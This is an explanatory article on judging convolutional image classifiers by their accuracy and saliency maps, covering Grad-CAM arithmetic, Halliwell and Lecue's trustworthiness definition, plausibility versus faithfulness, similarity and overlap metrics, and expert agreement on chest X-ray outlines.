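# Judging a convolutional network trustworthy by its predictions and its saliency maps

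## Saliency maps and the two-part definition of a trustworthy network

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that sorts images into classes such as "cat" or "sports car". Training adjusts its weights, which are millions of internal numbers, until its answers match the labels on a large set of example images. The trained network often classifies well, but people cannot tell from the weights why it gave a particular answer. Saliency methods are meant to help explain such answers. For one image and one class, a saliency method produces a saliency map, which is an image-sized grid of scores for how much each region counted towards the network's output. People usually view it as a heat map on top of the photograph.

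In *Trustworthy Convolutional Neural Networks* (September 2020), Halliwell and Lecue call a network trustworthy if it labels images correctly and users judge its saliency maps to be visually accurate. Nicholas Halliwell worked at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and Freddy Lecue at Inria and the technology company Thales. Applying their definition, or judging someone else's use of it, requires understanding how the network reaches its answer and where the scores in a map come from.

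### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 by 3 cells, across this grid. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative sum with zero. The results form a new grid, the activation map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs in the image. The pattern may be an edge in an early layer and something like an ear in a late one. Each layer has many filters, so it produces many activation maps, and the next layer runs its filters over the whole stack.

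Along the way the network shrinks the maps. Most designs use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Moving the filter two cells at a time also shrinks them. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) reached 9.08% error with this method on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, against 9.31% for a comparable network with pooling. With either method, one cell deep in the network summarises a large patch of the photograph. The deep maps are coarse but keep the image's layout, so the top left cell still corresponds to the top left of the picture.

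The final layers usually give up this layout and turn the maps into one score per class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used a typical network of the period. They trained it on 1.2 million images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its last layer had 1,000 outputs, one for each class. A formula known as softmax converts the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

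$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

A network with three classes, cat, dog and fox, might give them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's label is the class with the highest probability, here "cat".

Cross-entropy measures how badly these probabilities fit the true label. For one image, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. If the picture shows a cat, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.67, or about 0.4. If it shows a fox, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.09, or about 2.4. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average cross-entropy over many images. The formula doesn't include which parts of the image led to the prediction, so a network that gives "cat" a probability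 of 0.67 because of the whiskers has the same cross-entropy as one that does so because of the sofa.

### Tracing a score back to the image

The plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues is the oldest of the methods relevant here. It computes the derivative of one class's score with respect to every pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed a little. A single backward pass yields all the derivatives. The map shows their size regardless of sign, and for a colour image it keeps the largest of a pixel's three values. The method relies on the score behaving, close to a given image, roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, with the derivatives as the weights. Because this approximation is local, the map describes only the effect of tiny changes, and the score may respond quite differently when a whole object is removed.

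Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their pooling experiments, produces cleaner saliency maps by altering the backward pass. Each ReLU passes the signal back only if the unit was active for this image and the signal from the layer above is positive. As *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains, a pixel then stands out only if some path through active units connects it to the output, with a positive derivative at every step. Far more pixels are zero than in a plain gradient map, and the remaining shapes are crisp. However, the values are no longer true gradients, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge.

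The second drawback, which is more serious for judging a label, is that in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Guided Backpropagation map for "cat" looks almost the same as the map for "dog". In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) measured this by showing 43 crowd workers maps for images with two kinds of object and asking them to name the one each map depicted. The workers chose correctly for 44.44% of the Guided Backpropagation maps and 61.23% of the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, one of the two methods the paper proposed.

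### Grad-CAM by hand

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. It works on the activation maps of one convolutional layer, normally the last, where the filters respond to whole parts of objects and the layout of the image is still intact. The procedure for a class $c$ starts from its score before softmax, $y^c$, and from the gradient of that score with respect to every cell of every activation map $A^k$. It averages the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map, which leaves one weight per map:

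$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then multiplies each activation map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The example below shows the arithmetic for the class "cat", using invented numbers and a toy layer with two activation maps of 2 by 2 cells.

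| Cell | Map 1 | Gradient for map 1 | Map 2 | Gradient for map 2 | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0 |

The four gradients for map 1 average 0.5, and those for map 2 average −0.3, so more activity in map 1 would raise the cat score and more activity in map 2 would lower it. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 0 = 2.0 in the top left cell and 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7 in the bottom left. Both cells on the right are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. In the final map, the evidence for "cat" is on the left of the picture, mostly at the top.

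For "dog" the activation maps stay the same and only the gradients change. If the gradients average −0.2 for map 1 and 0.6 for map 2, the Grad-CAM values are 0 and 1.8 in the top row and 0.2 and 1.2 in the bottom row, so the dog map lies mainly on the right. Because its gradients change with the class, Grad-CAM separates classes where Guided Backpropagation fails to.

Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps without the final ReLU sometimes spread beyond the class in question, and they suggest that negative totals probably belong to other objects in the picture. Grad-CAM also averages the gradients across each feature map. In the example, the gradients for map 1 range from 0.2 to 0.8, but all four cells receive the weight 0.5. Grad-CAM therefore summarizes the network's sensitivity at one layer and loses some of the detail.

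The Grad-CAM map is also blurry. In VGG-16, a 16-layer network used in much of this research, the last convolutional layer has maps of only 14 by 14 cells, which Grad-CAM has to stretch smoothly to the size of the photograph. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the result by multiplying the stretched map, pixel by pixel, with the Guided Backpropagation map. For example, a pixel with a Guided Backpropagation value of 0.5 gets a combined value of 1.0 if its Grad-CAM value is 2.0, and 0 if its Grad-CAM value is 0. The combined map therefore shows the fine detail from Guided Backpropagation only in the regions that Grad-CAM selects. For the ImageNet class "tiger cat", it highlights the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves the dog beside the cat dark.

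### The definition and its four cases

Halliwell and Lecue noted that cross-entropy loss has no term for where the saliency map falls, even though training changes the weights that determine the map. A network can therefore learn weights that give the right label but a map that misses the object. They also noted that showing an engineer such a map does not help much, because it does not indicate which weights to change. They proposed a training loss with extra terms for the map.

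Halliwell and Lecue define a trustworthy network as one that predicts labels accurately and also yields "visually accurate post hoc saliency maps", with users judging the maps. "Post hoc" means that the method computes the map after the prediction, from a network that was not designed to explain itself. A map is visually accurate if it highlights the object of interest and inaccurate if it marks pixels outside that object as relevant. The definition sets no minimum number of correct labels or approved maps, and it leaves some maps hard to rank, such as two that highlight different parts of the same marmot. In Halliwell and Lecue's own test, 29 users compared maps from different networks.

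Every test image falls into one of four cases, because its label can be right or wrong and its map can be accurate or inaccurate. The paper illustrates these cases with photographs run through VGG-16. The everyday images in the table are made up.

| Case | Label | Map | An everyday image | The paper's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Accurate | A dog on a sofa, label "dog", map on the dog | A brambling (a kind of finch), label "brambling" |
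| 2 | Wrong | Accurate | A husky in a garden, label "wolf", map on the husky | A vulture, label "kite" |
| 3 | Right | Inaccurate | A rowing boat on a lake, label "boat", map on the water | Pajamas, label "pajama" |
| 4 | Wrong | Inaccurate | A cow on a beach, label "camel", map on the sand | A sports car, label "racer" |

Halliwell and Lecue want as many images as possible in Case 1 and few in the rest. The other three cases are different problems for someone who has to repair a network. In Case 2, the network seems to use evidence from the right place but fail to tell two similar things apart. (The paper's text and the caption of its results table both use Case 2 in this sense.) Case 4 suggests that the background may have caused the error. Accuracy figures conceal Case 3, because the network classifies the boat correctly until it is given a photo of one on a trailer. Case 3 was also the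 most common failure among the ordinary VGG-16 networks in the paper's experiment.

The sorting takes the dataset's label as the "true" one, but some labels are close in meaning, such as "racer" and "sports car". Selvaraju and colleagues traced some of VGG-16's mistakes to ambiguities of this kind in ImageNet. In Cases 2 and 4, the network's label differs from the true label, and Grad-CAM can draw a map for either. If the network labels a vulture as a kite, the map for "kite" shows the evidence for the network's label, and the map for "vulture" shows the evidence for the true one. Selvaraju and colleagues drew both maps when they studied errors, while Halliwell and Lecue's account of Grad-CAM refers to the true class. An evaluator has to choose one kind of map and use it throughout, since the same photograph could otherwise count as Case 2 under one map and Case 4 under the other.

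### Correct, convincing and deserving of trust

The definition joins a correct label, a map that looks right, and a network that deserves trust, but each can occur without the others. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The network did well on further images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. Grad-CAM maps indicated that it relied on faces and hairstyles. Consistent with this, it labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training images, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set.

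Most of the first network's labels were right. A saliency map on a doctor's face lies on the object of interest, so a user who checks only whether the map covers the doctor could well approve it. Many images would then fall in Case 1 of the 2020 definition, even though the network was sorting people by gender.

Part of the difficulty is the word "trustworthy". Trust is a person's attitude to a system, and a system is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. Writers on AI often confuse the two. In a review of work from two AI ethics conferences, *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers treat trustworthiness as an objective attribute of the system and others as the perception of the person who relies on it. Trust also depends on things unrelated to the system. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which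 users' expertise and personality predicted how much they trusted a system. Halliwell and Lecue's definition mixes trust with trustworthiness. It names a property of the network, but half of it depends on asking users what they see, and the paper defends that half largely on the ground that bad maps make users lose trust.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) offers stricter definitions. A system is trustworthy with respect to a particular "contract", such as correct diagnosis or equal treatment of men and women, if it is capable of keeping that contract. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, which means that a change in the system's real ability would change the trust. A user who trusts a program because of its polished interface has unwarranted trust, since the interface would look just as polished if the predictions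 got worse. Likewise, the confidence that saliency maps inspire would be unwarranted if the network could get worse while its maps still looked good.

Their account also gives the definition's two halves separate roles. Accuracy on test images supports what Jacovi and Miller call extrinsic trust, which comes from observing behaviour. Saliency maps are meant to support intrinsic trust, which comes from the reasoning behind the behaviour. Intrinsic trust has two conditions: the user must understand the network's true reasoning process, and that process must match the user's idea of sound reasoning. When users approve a map because it covers the object, they check the second condition but assume the first.

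Judging a network by its saliency maps takes for granted that a plausible explanation is also a faithful one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the plausibility of an explanation as how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper is about language software, but the distinction also applies to images. Suppose a saliency method applied to the doctor and nurse network had highlighted stethoscopes and white coats. Most people would have found the map convincing, since a stethoscope is a sensible clue to a doctor. The map would have been plausible but unfaithful, because the network was using faces and hair, and the bias would have stayed hidden.

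Users could not have caught this by studying the map more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human judgement measures plausibility instead. This argument is hard to fault, and it implies that the second half of the 2020 definition tests plausibility, whatever users believe they are assessing. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation simplifies the model and so loses something, and that researchers should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their definitions and graded view. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats validating faithfulness as an open problem,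 since researchers can assess it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

Halliwell and Lecue cite work showing that some saliency methods are not robust and that maps can be manipulated. In a footnote, however, they limit the paper to errors that come from the network, so they treat an inaccurate map as a sign of badly chosen weights. This is a large assumption, because a map that highlights the water beside the boat may mean that the network used the water, or that it used the boat and the saliency method misplaced the evidence. Grad-CAM averages away part of the gradient and uses a single layer, which Halliwell and Lecue concede may not represent everything the network has learned.

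Selvaraju and colleagues give a rough idea of how much room this leaves for error. They covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the network's score changed, and compared those changes with the maps. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Both beat the older methods, and covering patches is an imperfect measure of what a network uses. But with agreement this loose, a single map is weak evidence for or against the network, whether it is well placed or misplaced.

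## Choosing what counts as a visually accurate map

The rule that an accurate map highlights the object of interest excludes a map that highlights the water beside a boat, but it doesn't specify how much of the object a map must cover or which part matters most. Halliwell and Lecue illustrate this when they discuss the limits of their method, using two hypothetical networks and one photograph of a marmot, a large ground squirrel. One network's map highlights the animal's face, and the other's highlights part of the face and part of the body. Both maps highlight only the marmot, and their values add up to the same total. Halliwell and Lecue conclude that it is unclear which map is more visually accurate.

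Visual accuracy is about how a saliency map looks next to the object, so someone has to decide how it should look. The photograph does not settle this, and neither does ground truth, which would be the regions the network really used and which nobody knows in advance. If the evaluator does not decide, each user will. Suppose six out of ten users expect a map to cover most of the marmot, and the other four accept any map that stays on the animal. A map that highlights only the face then gets four approvals out of ten. An evaluator with a different mix of users would get a different figure for the same network.

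### What a similarity score can settle

Halliwell and Lecue also compared maps with a formula, the structural similarity index or SSIM. For two images $x$ and $y$ it is the product of two fractions:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\times\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

Here $\mu$ is an image's average value and $\sigma^2$ is its variance, which measures how widely the values spread around the average. The covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ is positive if the two images tend to be bright in the same places, and negative if one tends to be dark where the other is bright. The constants $c_1=(0.01L)^2$ and $c_2=(0.03L)^2$ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. The dynamic range $L$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values a pixel can take, which is 1 for a map with values from 0 to 1 and 255 for an ordinary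 8-bit image. Two identical images have an SSIM of 1.

Halliwell and Lecue report an SSIM of 99.9, apparently as a percentage, for the two marmot maps, and attribute it to the maps' equal averages. Equal averages make the left-hand fraction of the SSIM formula equal to 1, but the right-hand fraction depends on where the bright pixels are, so equal averages alone do not explain the score.

Two maps can have the same average and still be far from 99.9% similar. Suppose each map has 100 pixels, with 10 set to 1 and the rest to 0, and the two have no bright pixels in common. Both averages are 0.1, and both variances are 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09. The covariance is 0 − 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.01. If $L$ is 1, then $c_2$ is 0.0009, and the right-hand fraction, computed over the whole map, is (−0.02 + 0.0009) / (0.18 + 0.0009), or about −0.11. The left-hand fraction is 1 because the averages are equal, so the SSIM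 is also about −0.11.

If $L$ is 255, however, $c_2$ is about 58.5, which is much larger than the other terms in the fraction. The result is (−0.02 + 58.5225) / (0.18 + 58.5225), or about 0.997. With a constant this large, any two maps with values between 0 and 1 are scored as almost identical, as the table shows for different amounts of overlap.

| Bright pixels in common | SSIM with L = 1 | SSIM with L = 255 |
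|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | −0.11 | 0.997 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.45 | 0.998 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 |

A wrong setting for $L$ could therefore explain the marmot figure. It could also explain why, in the paper's main experiment, the maps of the ordinary VGG-16 and the two retrained networks had SSIMs of 99.8 and 99.4, although users could tell the maps apart. Halliwell and Lecue do not report the value of $L$, so this is only a possibility. Another possible explanation is the common practice of computing SSIM in small windows and averaging the results. A window in which both maps are blank scores exactly 1, so two mostly empty maps can get a high average. In a separate experiment with a different network, the paper gives SSIMs of .78 and .64 on the scale from 0 to 1, so the maps or the settings must have differed there.

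Even a correctly computed SSIM would not show which marmot map is better. The formula gives the same result if $x$ and $y$ change places, so a retrained network whose map has moved from the water to the boat gets the same score as one whose map has moved the other way. Halliwell and Lecue acknowledge that the index shows only that two maps differ, not which is more correct. To judge that, an evaluator needs to compare the maps with something else.

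### The whole object, a distinguishing part, or the surroundings too

Under the simplest standard, a map is accurate if it covers the whole object, such as a marmot, and little else. Anyone who can recognise a marmot can apply this standard. However, a network that relies on the marmot's face would fail it, even if the face is enough to tell a marmot from every other class.

Requiring the map to mark distinguishing parts is stricter in one way, because it has to mark whatever sets the class apart, and looser in another, because it may ignore the rest. This standard would have exposed the problem with the network that sorted doctors from nurses by their faces and hair, since a face does not distinguish the two. But it takes a lot of work, because somebody has to list the distinguishing parts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of which are dog breeds. The list may also leave out a good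 cue that people do not normally notice.

The features that distinguish a class depend on which class it is compared with. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) sort the questions behind a saliency map by whether they name an alternative ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?" or just "Why husky?") and by how broad the class is ("Why dog?" or "Why husky?"). They point out that fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the picture shows a dog and not a cat. A user who doesn't know which question a map answers can easily misread it.

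The questions lead to different calculations as well as different readings. To adapt Grad-CAM to a comparison, Elisha and colleagues replace the score of one class with the difference between two scores, $f_A - f_B$, and take its gradients. They also omit the final ReLU because negative values now carry information about the other class. For a broad class such as "dog", they add up the scores of all the classes in it.

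This example uses invented numbers for a husky in the snow. Activation map 1 responds to any dog's fur, and activation map 2 responds to pale eyes and pointed ears. The averaged gradients for "husky" are 0.5 for map 1 and 0.4 for map 2. For "shih-tzu" they are 0.5 and −0.2. The gradients of the "husky" score minus the "shih-tzu" score are therefore 0 and 0.6.

| Region | Map 1 (fur) | Map 2 (eyes and ears) | "Why husky?" | "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" |
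|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Snow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the same network and photograph, the Grad-CAM map for "Why husky?" covers the whole dog, while the map for "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" covers only the head, because fur raises both breeds' scores equally and so doesn't affect the comparison. Both maps are correct Grad-CAM results. A user who expects to see the whole dog would reject the second map, and one who expects the distinguishing features might find the first too vague.

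The 2020 experiment used ordinary Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce maps for plain questions such as "Why husky?" It is reasonable to require such a map to include at least one distinguishing feature, even if it also covers other parts of the dog. It would be unfair to require it to show only the features that separate a husky from a shih-tzu, since the calculation never involved a shih-tzu. The map for "Why husky?" in the table passes this test because it includes the eyes and ears, while a map that marks only a doctor's face fails. For images in Case 2, where the network has the right object but the wrong label, a map that compares the two labels is more useful for finding the fault. If a network labels a husky as a wolf, the map for "Why wolf and not husky?" shows which part of the picture led it to choose wolf over husky.

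Both standards treat everything outside the object as irrelevant, which is sometimes too strict. Rails are decent evidence for a train. Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest, so a map that includes the edges of the lungs isn't necessarily wrong. A standard that accepts the object plus useful context allows for such cases. But useful context and spurious cues look the same on a map, and an evaluator who decides what counts as context after seeing the maps can excuse almost anything.

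A very generous standard can let nearly every map through. For example, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how far each map of a chest X-ray concentrated on the chest region as a whole. They divided the share of the map's values inside the region by the share of the image that the region takes up. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1. If the chest fills 60% of the image and holds 90% of the map's values, the map scores 1.5. They computed this score for every finding that a convolutional network reported as present. The median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites, and fewer than 3% of the maps scored below 1.

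Correct and incorrect reports had much the same values. At the hospital where the network was trained, the measure separated right from wrong reports no better than chance (0.484, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On images from Vietnam it scored 0.618, but the network's own confidence scored 0.685. A standard this loose is also a problem for anyone applying the 2020 definition. If nearly every map passes, nearly every correctly labelled image falls into Case 1, and the joint share nearly equals the accuracy.

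### Comparing a map with an outline

An evaluator can also calculate a map's visual accuracy. Someone draws a box or outline around the object, called an annotation mask, and a program compares the map with it. In the pointing game, the program checks only whether the map's highest-valued pixel lies inside the mask. If it does, the map scores a hit. The hit rate is the share of images with a hit.

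Mask overlap uses more of the map. The program keeps all pixels above some threshold and compares them with the mask. The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU, which divides the area the two share by the total area they cover. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. A simpler measure is the share of the kept area that lies inside the mask.

In a hypothetical example, a photograph of a husky in the snow is divided into 100 cells, and an outline of the dog covers 20 of them. Three maps might compare with the outline as follows.

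| Map | Cells kept | Kept cells on the dog | Highest value | Pointing game | IoU | Share on the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face only | 8 | 8 | On the muzzle | Hit | 8/20 = 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Whole dog, with some snow | 25 | 20 | On the snow by the tail | Miss | 20/25 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Snow around the paws | 20 | 4 | On a paw | Hit | 4/36 = 0.11 | 0.20 |

Each measure has a built-in standard. IoU uses the whole-object standard, so the map of the face scores only 0.40 even though it lies entirely on the dog. A map of any part of the dog can pass the pointing game, but the map of the snow around the paws also passes, because its highest-valued pixel happened to fall on the dog. The share on the dog is closest to the 2020 paper's rule, which counts high values outside the object against a map but does not require full coverage.

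The measures also require an outline of the object. Halliwell and Lecue did not want to assume that a dataset came with annotations, so they used neither the pointing game nor a related measure called localization error. Elisha and colleagues point out that such measures assume the plain question, "Why husky?" The outline of the husky stays the same when the question is "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", so a map that correctly answers the comparison scores lower for leaving out the body.

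The threshold matters too. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew boxes around the high values of Grad-CAM maps and compared them with 984 boxes drawn by radiologists. At a threshold halfway up each map's range, the typical Grad-CAM box was 2.80 times the size of the radiologist's box, and 12.3% of the boxes reached an IoU of 0.5. At a threshold of 65%, the typical box shrank to 1.36 times the size, and only 5.3% reached an IoU of 0.5. The share reaching an IoU of 0.1 barely changed, from 56.9% to 57.8%. The network and the maps were the same at both thresholds, so an overlap score is hard to interpret without the threshold and the IoU required to count as a match.

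A map can also do well because objects tend to be in the same place. Qiu tested for this by keeping the size of each predicted box and changing its position: shifted, placed at random, or fixed at the centre of the image. If these substitutes pass as often as the real maps, the pass rate is weak evidence about the network. For enlarged hearts, the best substitute passed the lenient mark in every image, since the heart is large and always in about the same spot. On the other seven findings, Grad-CAM clearly beat the substitutes in only three or four, depending on how Qiu measured overlap. Radiologists' own boxes did better on a second dataset, which suggests the test is not impossibly hard. They beat their displaced copies on four to seven findings out of seven or eight, against two or three for Grad-CAM. Researchers who work with ordinary photographs already use baselines of this kind, and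 they should also be used for pet datasets in which the animals are usually centred.

Overlap also doesn't measure what the network used. Qiu proposed improving the boxes by combining the network's map with one from a separate model, and this raised the overlap scores. But when Qiu covered patches of the image to see which affected the network's output, the combined maps matched the results worse than ordinary Grad-CAM maps did.

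### How well experts agree on the outline

Researchers have tested expert outlines most thoroughly in radiology, because doctors need to know where a disease is as well as whether it is there. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. A separate group of three radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The researchers scored both the saliency maps and the second group against the first group's outlines, so that they could compare the maps with realistic human performance as well as with a perfect score.

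Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven saliency methods tested, but in the July 2022 version its hit rate was on average 29.4% below that of the second group of radiologists, and its average IoU was 26.6% below theirs. This comparison included only images in which the network had correctly detected the finding, so wrong predictions did not lower the maps' scores. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

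The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but the highest value of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline of the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network or the saliency method caused the poor placement. The first group's outlines are ground truth for where the finding is, but they don't show which pixels the network relied on.

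For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% higher than that of the second group of radiologists. A blurry heat map is unlikely to locate the disease better than a specialist. More likely, radiologists disagree about where the edges of consolidation lie, and the large, smooth area on the heat map happened to match the first group's outlines more closely than the second group's did.

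Qiu's later comparison of the two groups' outlines supports this reading. Both groups had received the same instructions, but the second drew consistently smaller outlines, with a median area of 0.682 times the first group's. The choice of standard changed the result. When Qiu swapped the groups' roles and treated the second group's outlines as the correct ones, the number of findings on which radiologists beat their displaced boxes fell from seven out of eight to four.

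Chapagai and colleagues used the same outlines with a newly trained network and got similar results. The highest value of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of 520 findings, and the radiologists' points did so for 88.8%, so experts missed each other's outlines about one time in nine. Other recent projects, such as *MedicalPatchNet*, still score their maps against these outlines, and *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) treats the radiologists' result as an upper limit set by the differences between readers. This is sensible, because a hit rate of 80% would be poor if experts reached 99%, but close to the practical limit if they reached 89%.

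How well experts agree depends on what they have to mark. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, radiologists drew boxes around the heart and lungs, and the average IoU between two radiologists' boxes was about 0.92. These organs have clear edges and well-understood names. Agreement on whether a finding is present can be lower. *CheXthought* (2026) collected more than 47,000 readings of about 22,700 X-rays and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.70 for fractures, which are rare but distinctive, and 0.60 for lung lesions. *CheXthought* attributes most of the disagreement to vague label definitions rather than to how rare the findings are.

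Two careful people will draw nearly the same outline around a dog in a photograph. They probably agree about as well as they would on the heart and lungs on a chest X-ray, and better than on a patch of consolidation. But dog breeders and casual visitors to a park may not agree on which parts distinguish a husky. An evaluator who uses a list of such parts should have two people write it independently and compare the results before anyone judges a map.

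### Accepting more than one right answer

The marmot problem is awkward mainly because it assumes that one of the two maps must be better. Halliwell and Lecue later dropped this assumption in a different area, knowledge graphs, in a 2022 paper with Gandon, *A Simplified Benchmark for Ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples such as "Louis XIV, has parent, Louis XIII". A neural network predicts missing facts, and an explanation method picks out the known facts that supposedly led to the prediction. A prediction may have several valid explanations. For example, a person's grandmother may be inferred from two parent links or from their brother's grandmother.

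Halliwell and colleagues built a graph of the French royal family with six types of relationship, and a rule-based program listed the possible explanations for each: three for a spouse, six for a grandparent, seven for a brother or sister, and nine for a child or parent. They asked 42 people of 11 nationalities, with and without a background in computer science, to score how intuitive each explanation was. They averaged the scores and scaled them to between 0 and 1.

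The benchmark uses these scores as weights in adapted versions of precision and recall. Ordinary precision measures how much of a proposed explanation is right, and recall measures how much of the right explanation the method found. Both give a perfect score to any exact match, even if people find the explanation baffling. The weighted versions give a lower score to a match with an unintuitive explanation. Another measure, max-Jaccard, compares the proposed explanation with every valid one and takes the highest score. Jaccard similarity is the same calculation as IoU, applied to sets of facts instead of areas of an image.

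Suppose the marmot covers 40 cells of an image, its face covers 10 of these, and the evaluator accepts either outline and takes the higher IoU as the score. A map with 8 cells on the face and 2 on the neck has an IoU of 8/12, or 0.67, with the face and 10/40, or 0.25, with the whole animal, so it scores 0.67. A map that covers 36 cells of the animal, including the face, has an IoU of 10/36, or 0.28, with the face and 36/40, or 0.90, with the whole animal, so it scores 0.90. Both maps do well, but the first would have failed under the whole-object standard alone.

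In the original setting, both explanation methods scored low even though the test accepted several answers. ExplaiNE reached an average max-Jaccard of 0.174 and GNNExplainer 0.11. Halliwell and colleagues also found that neither method consistently picked the explanations that people had rated highest.

The approach is hard to copy for images for two reasons. First, a program derived the valid explanations in the knowledge graph from logical rules, and people only ranked them. No such program exists for a photograph of a marmot, so the evaluator has to decide which outlines are acceptable. Second, the scores measure how intuitive people find an explanation, which is again plausibility. In *Evaluating Explanations of Relational Graph Convolutional Network Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs*, a summary of his thesis, Halliwell (2022) asks whether a bad explanation comes from a flawed explanation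 method or from a network that has learned a poor representation of the data, a question set aside in the 2020 paper.

### A standard to write down in advance

Some evaluators put their standards in writing, so readers can see how a different standard would change the result. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heat maps of chest X-rays on a five-point scale. A 5 means that the hotspot is centred precisely on the disease, a 4 that it covers the disease with minor spillover, a 3 that it overlaps the disease but is imprecise, a 2 that it overlaps minimally, and a 1 that the map fails to locate the disease and focuses on medical hardware. The experts gave 44.8% of the maps a 5 and 26.7% a 1. If a map needs at least a 4 to pass, 54.3% pass, and if it needs at least a 3, 62.1% do.

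However, the scale does not define a grade for a map centred on one part of a large finding, which is the medical version of the marmot problem. The lowest grade also combines a result (the map misses the disease) with a cause (it marks a pacemaker), so a map that misses the disease and marks an empty corner has no obvious grade.

For a network that classifies everyday photographs, an evaluator could adopt the following rules before looking at any maps.

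1. Use the Grad-CAM map for the network's own label, and tell users that it answers the plain question "Why this label?".
2. Have two people outline the object that the dataset's label refers to, without seeing the map. If the IoU of their outlines is below 0.7, count the image as unclear and report the number of such images.
3. Keep only the cells with at least half of the map's highest value.
4. Call the map accurate if at least three quarters of the kept area lies inside both outlines. It does not have to cover the whole object.
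5. If two classes look alike, list their distinguishing parts in advance. The kept area must then include at least one of them.
6. Treat the surroundings as outside the object, unless the list for that class names them as useful context.
7. Move each kept area to the centre of its image and apply rule 4 again. Publish this pass rate next to the real one.

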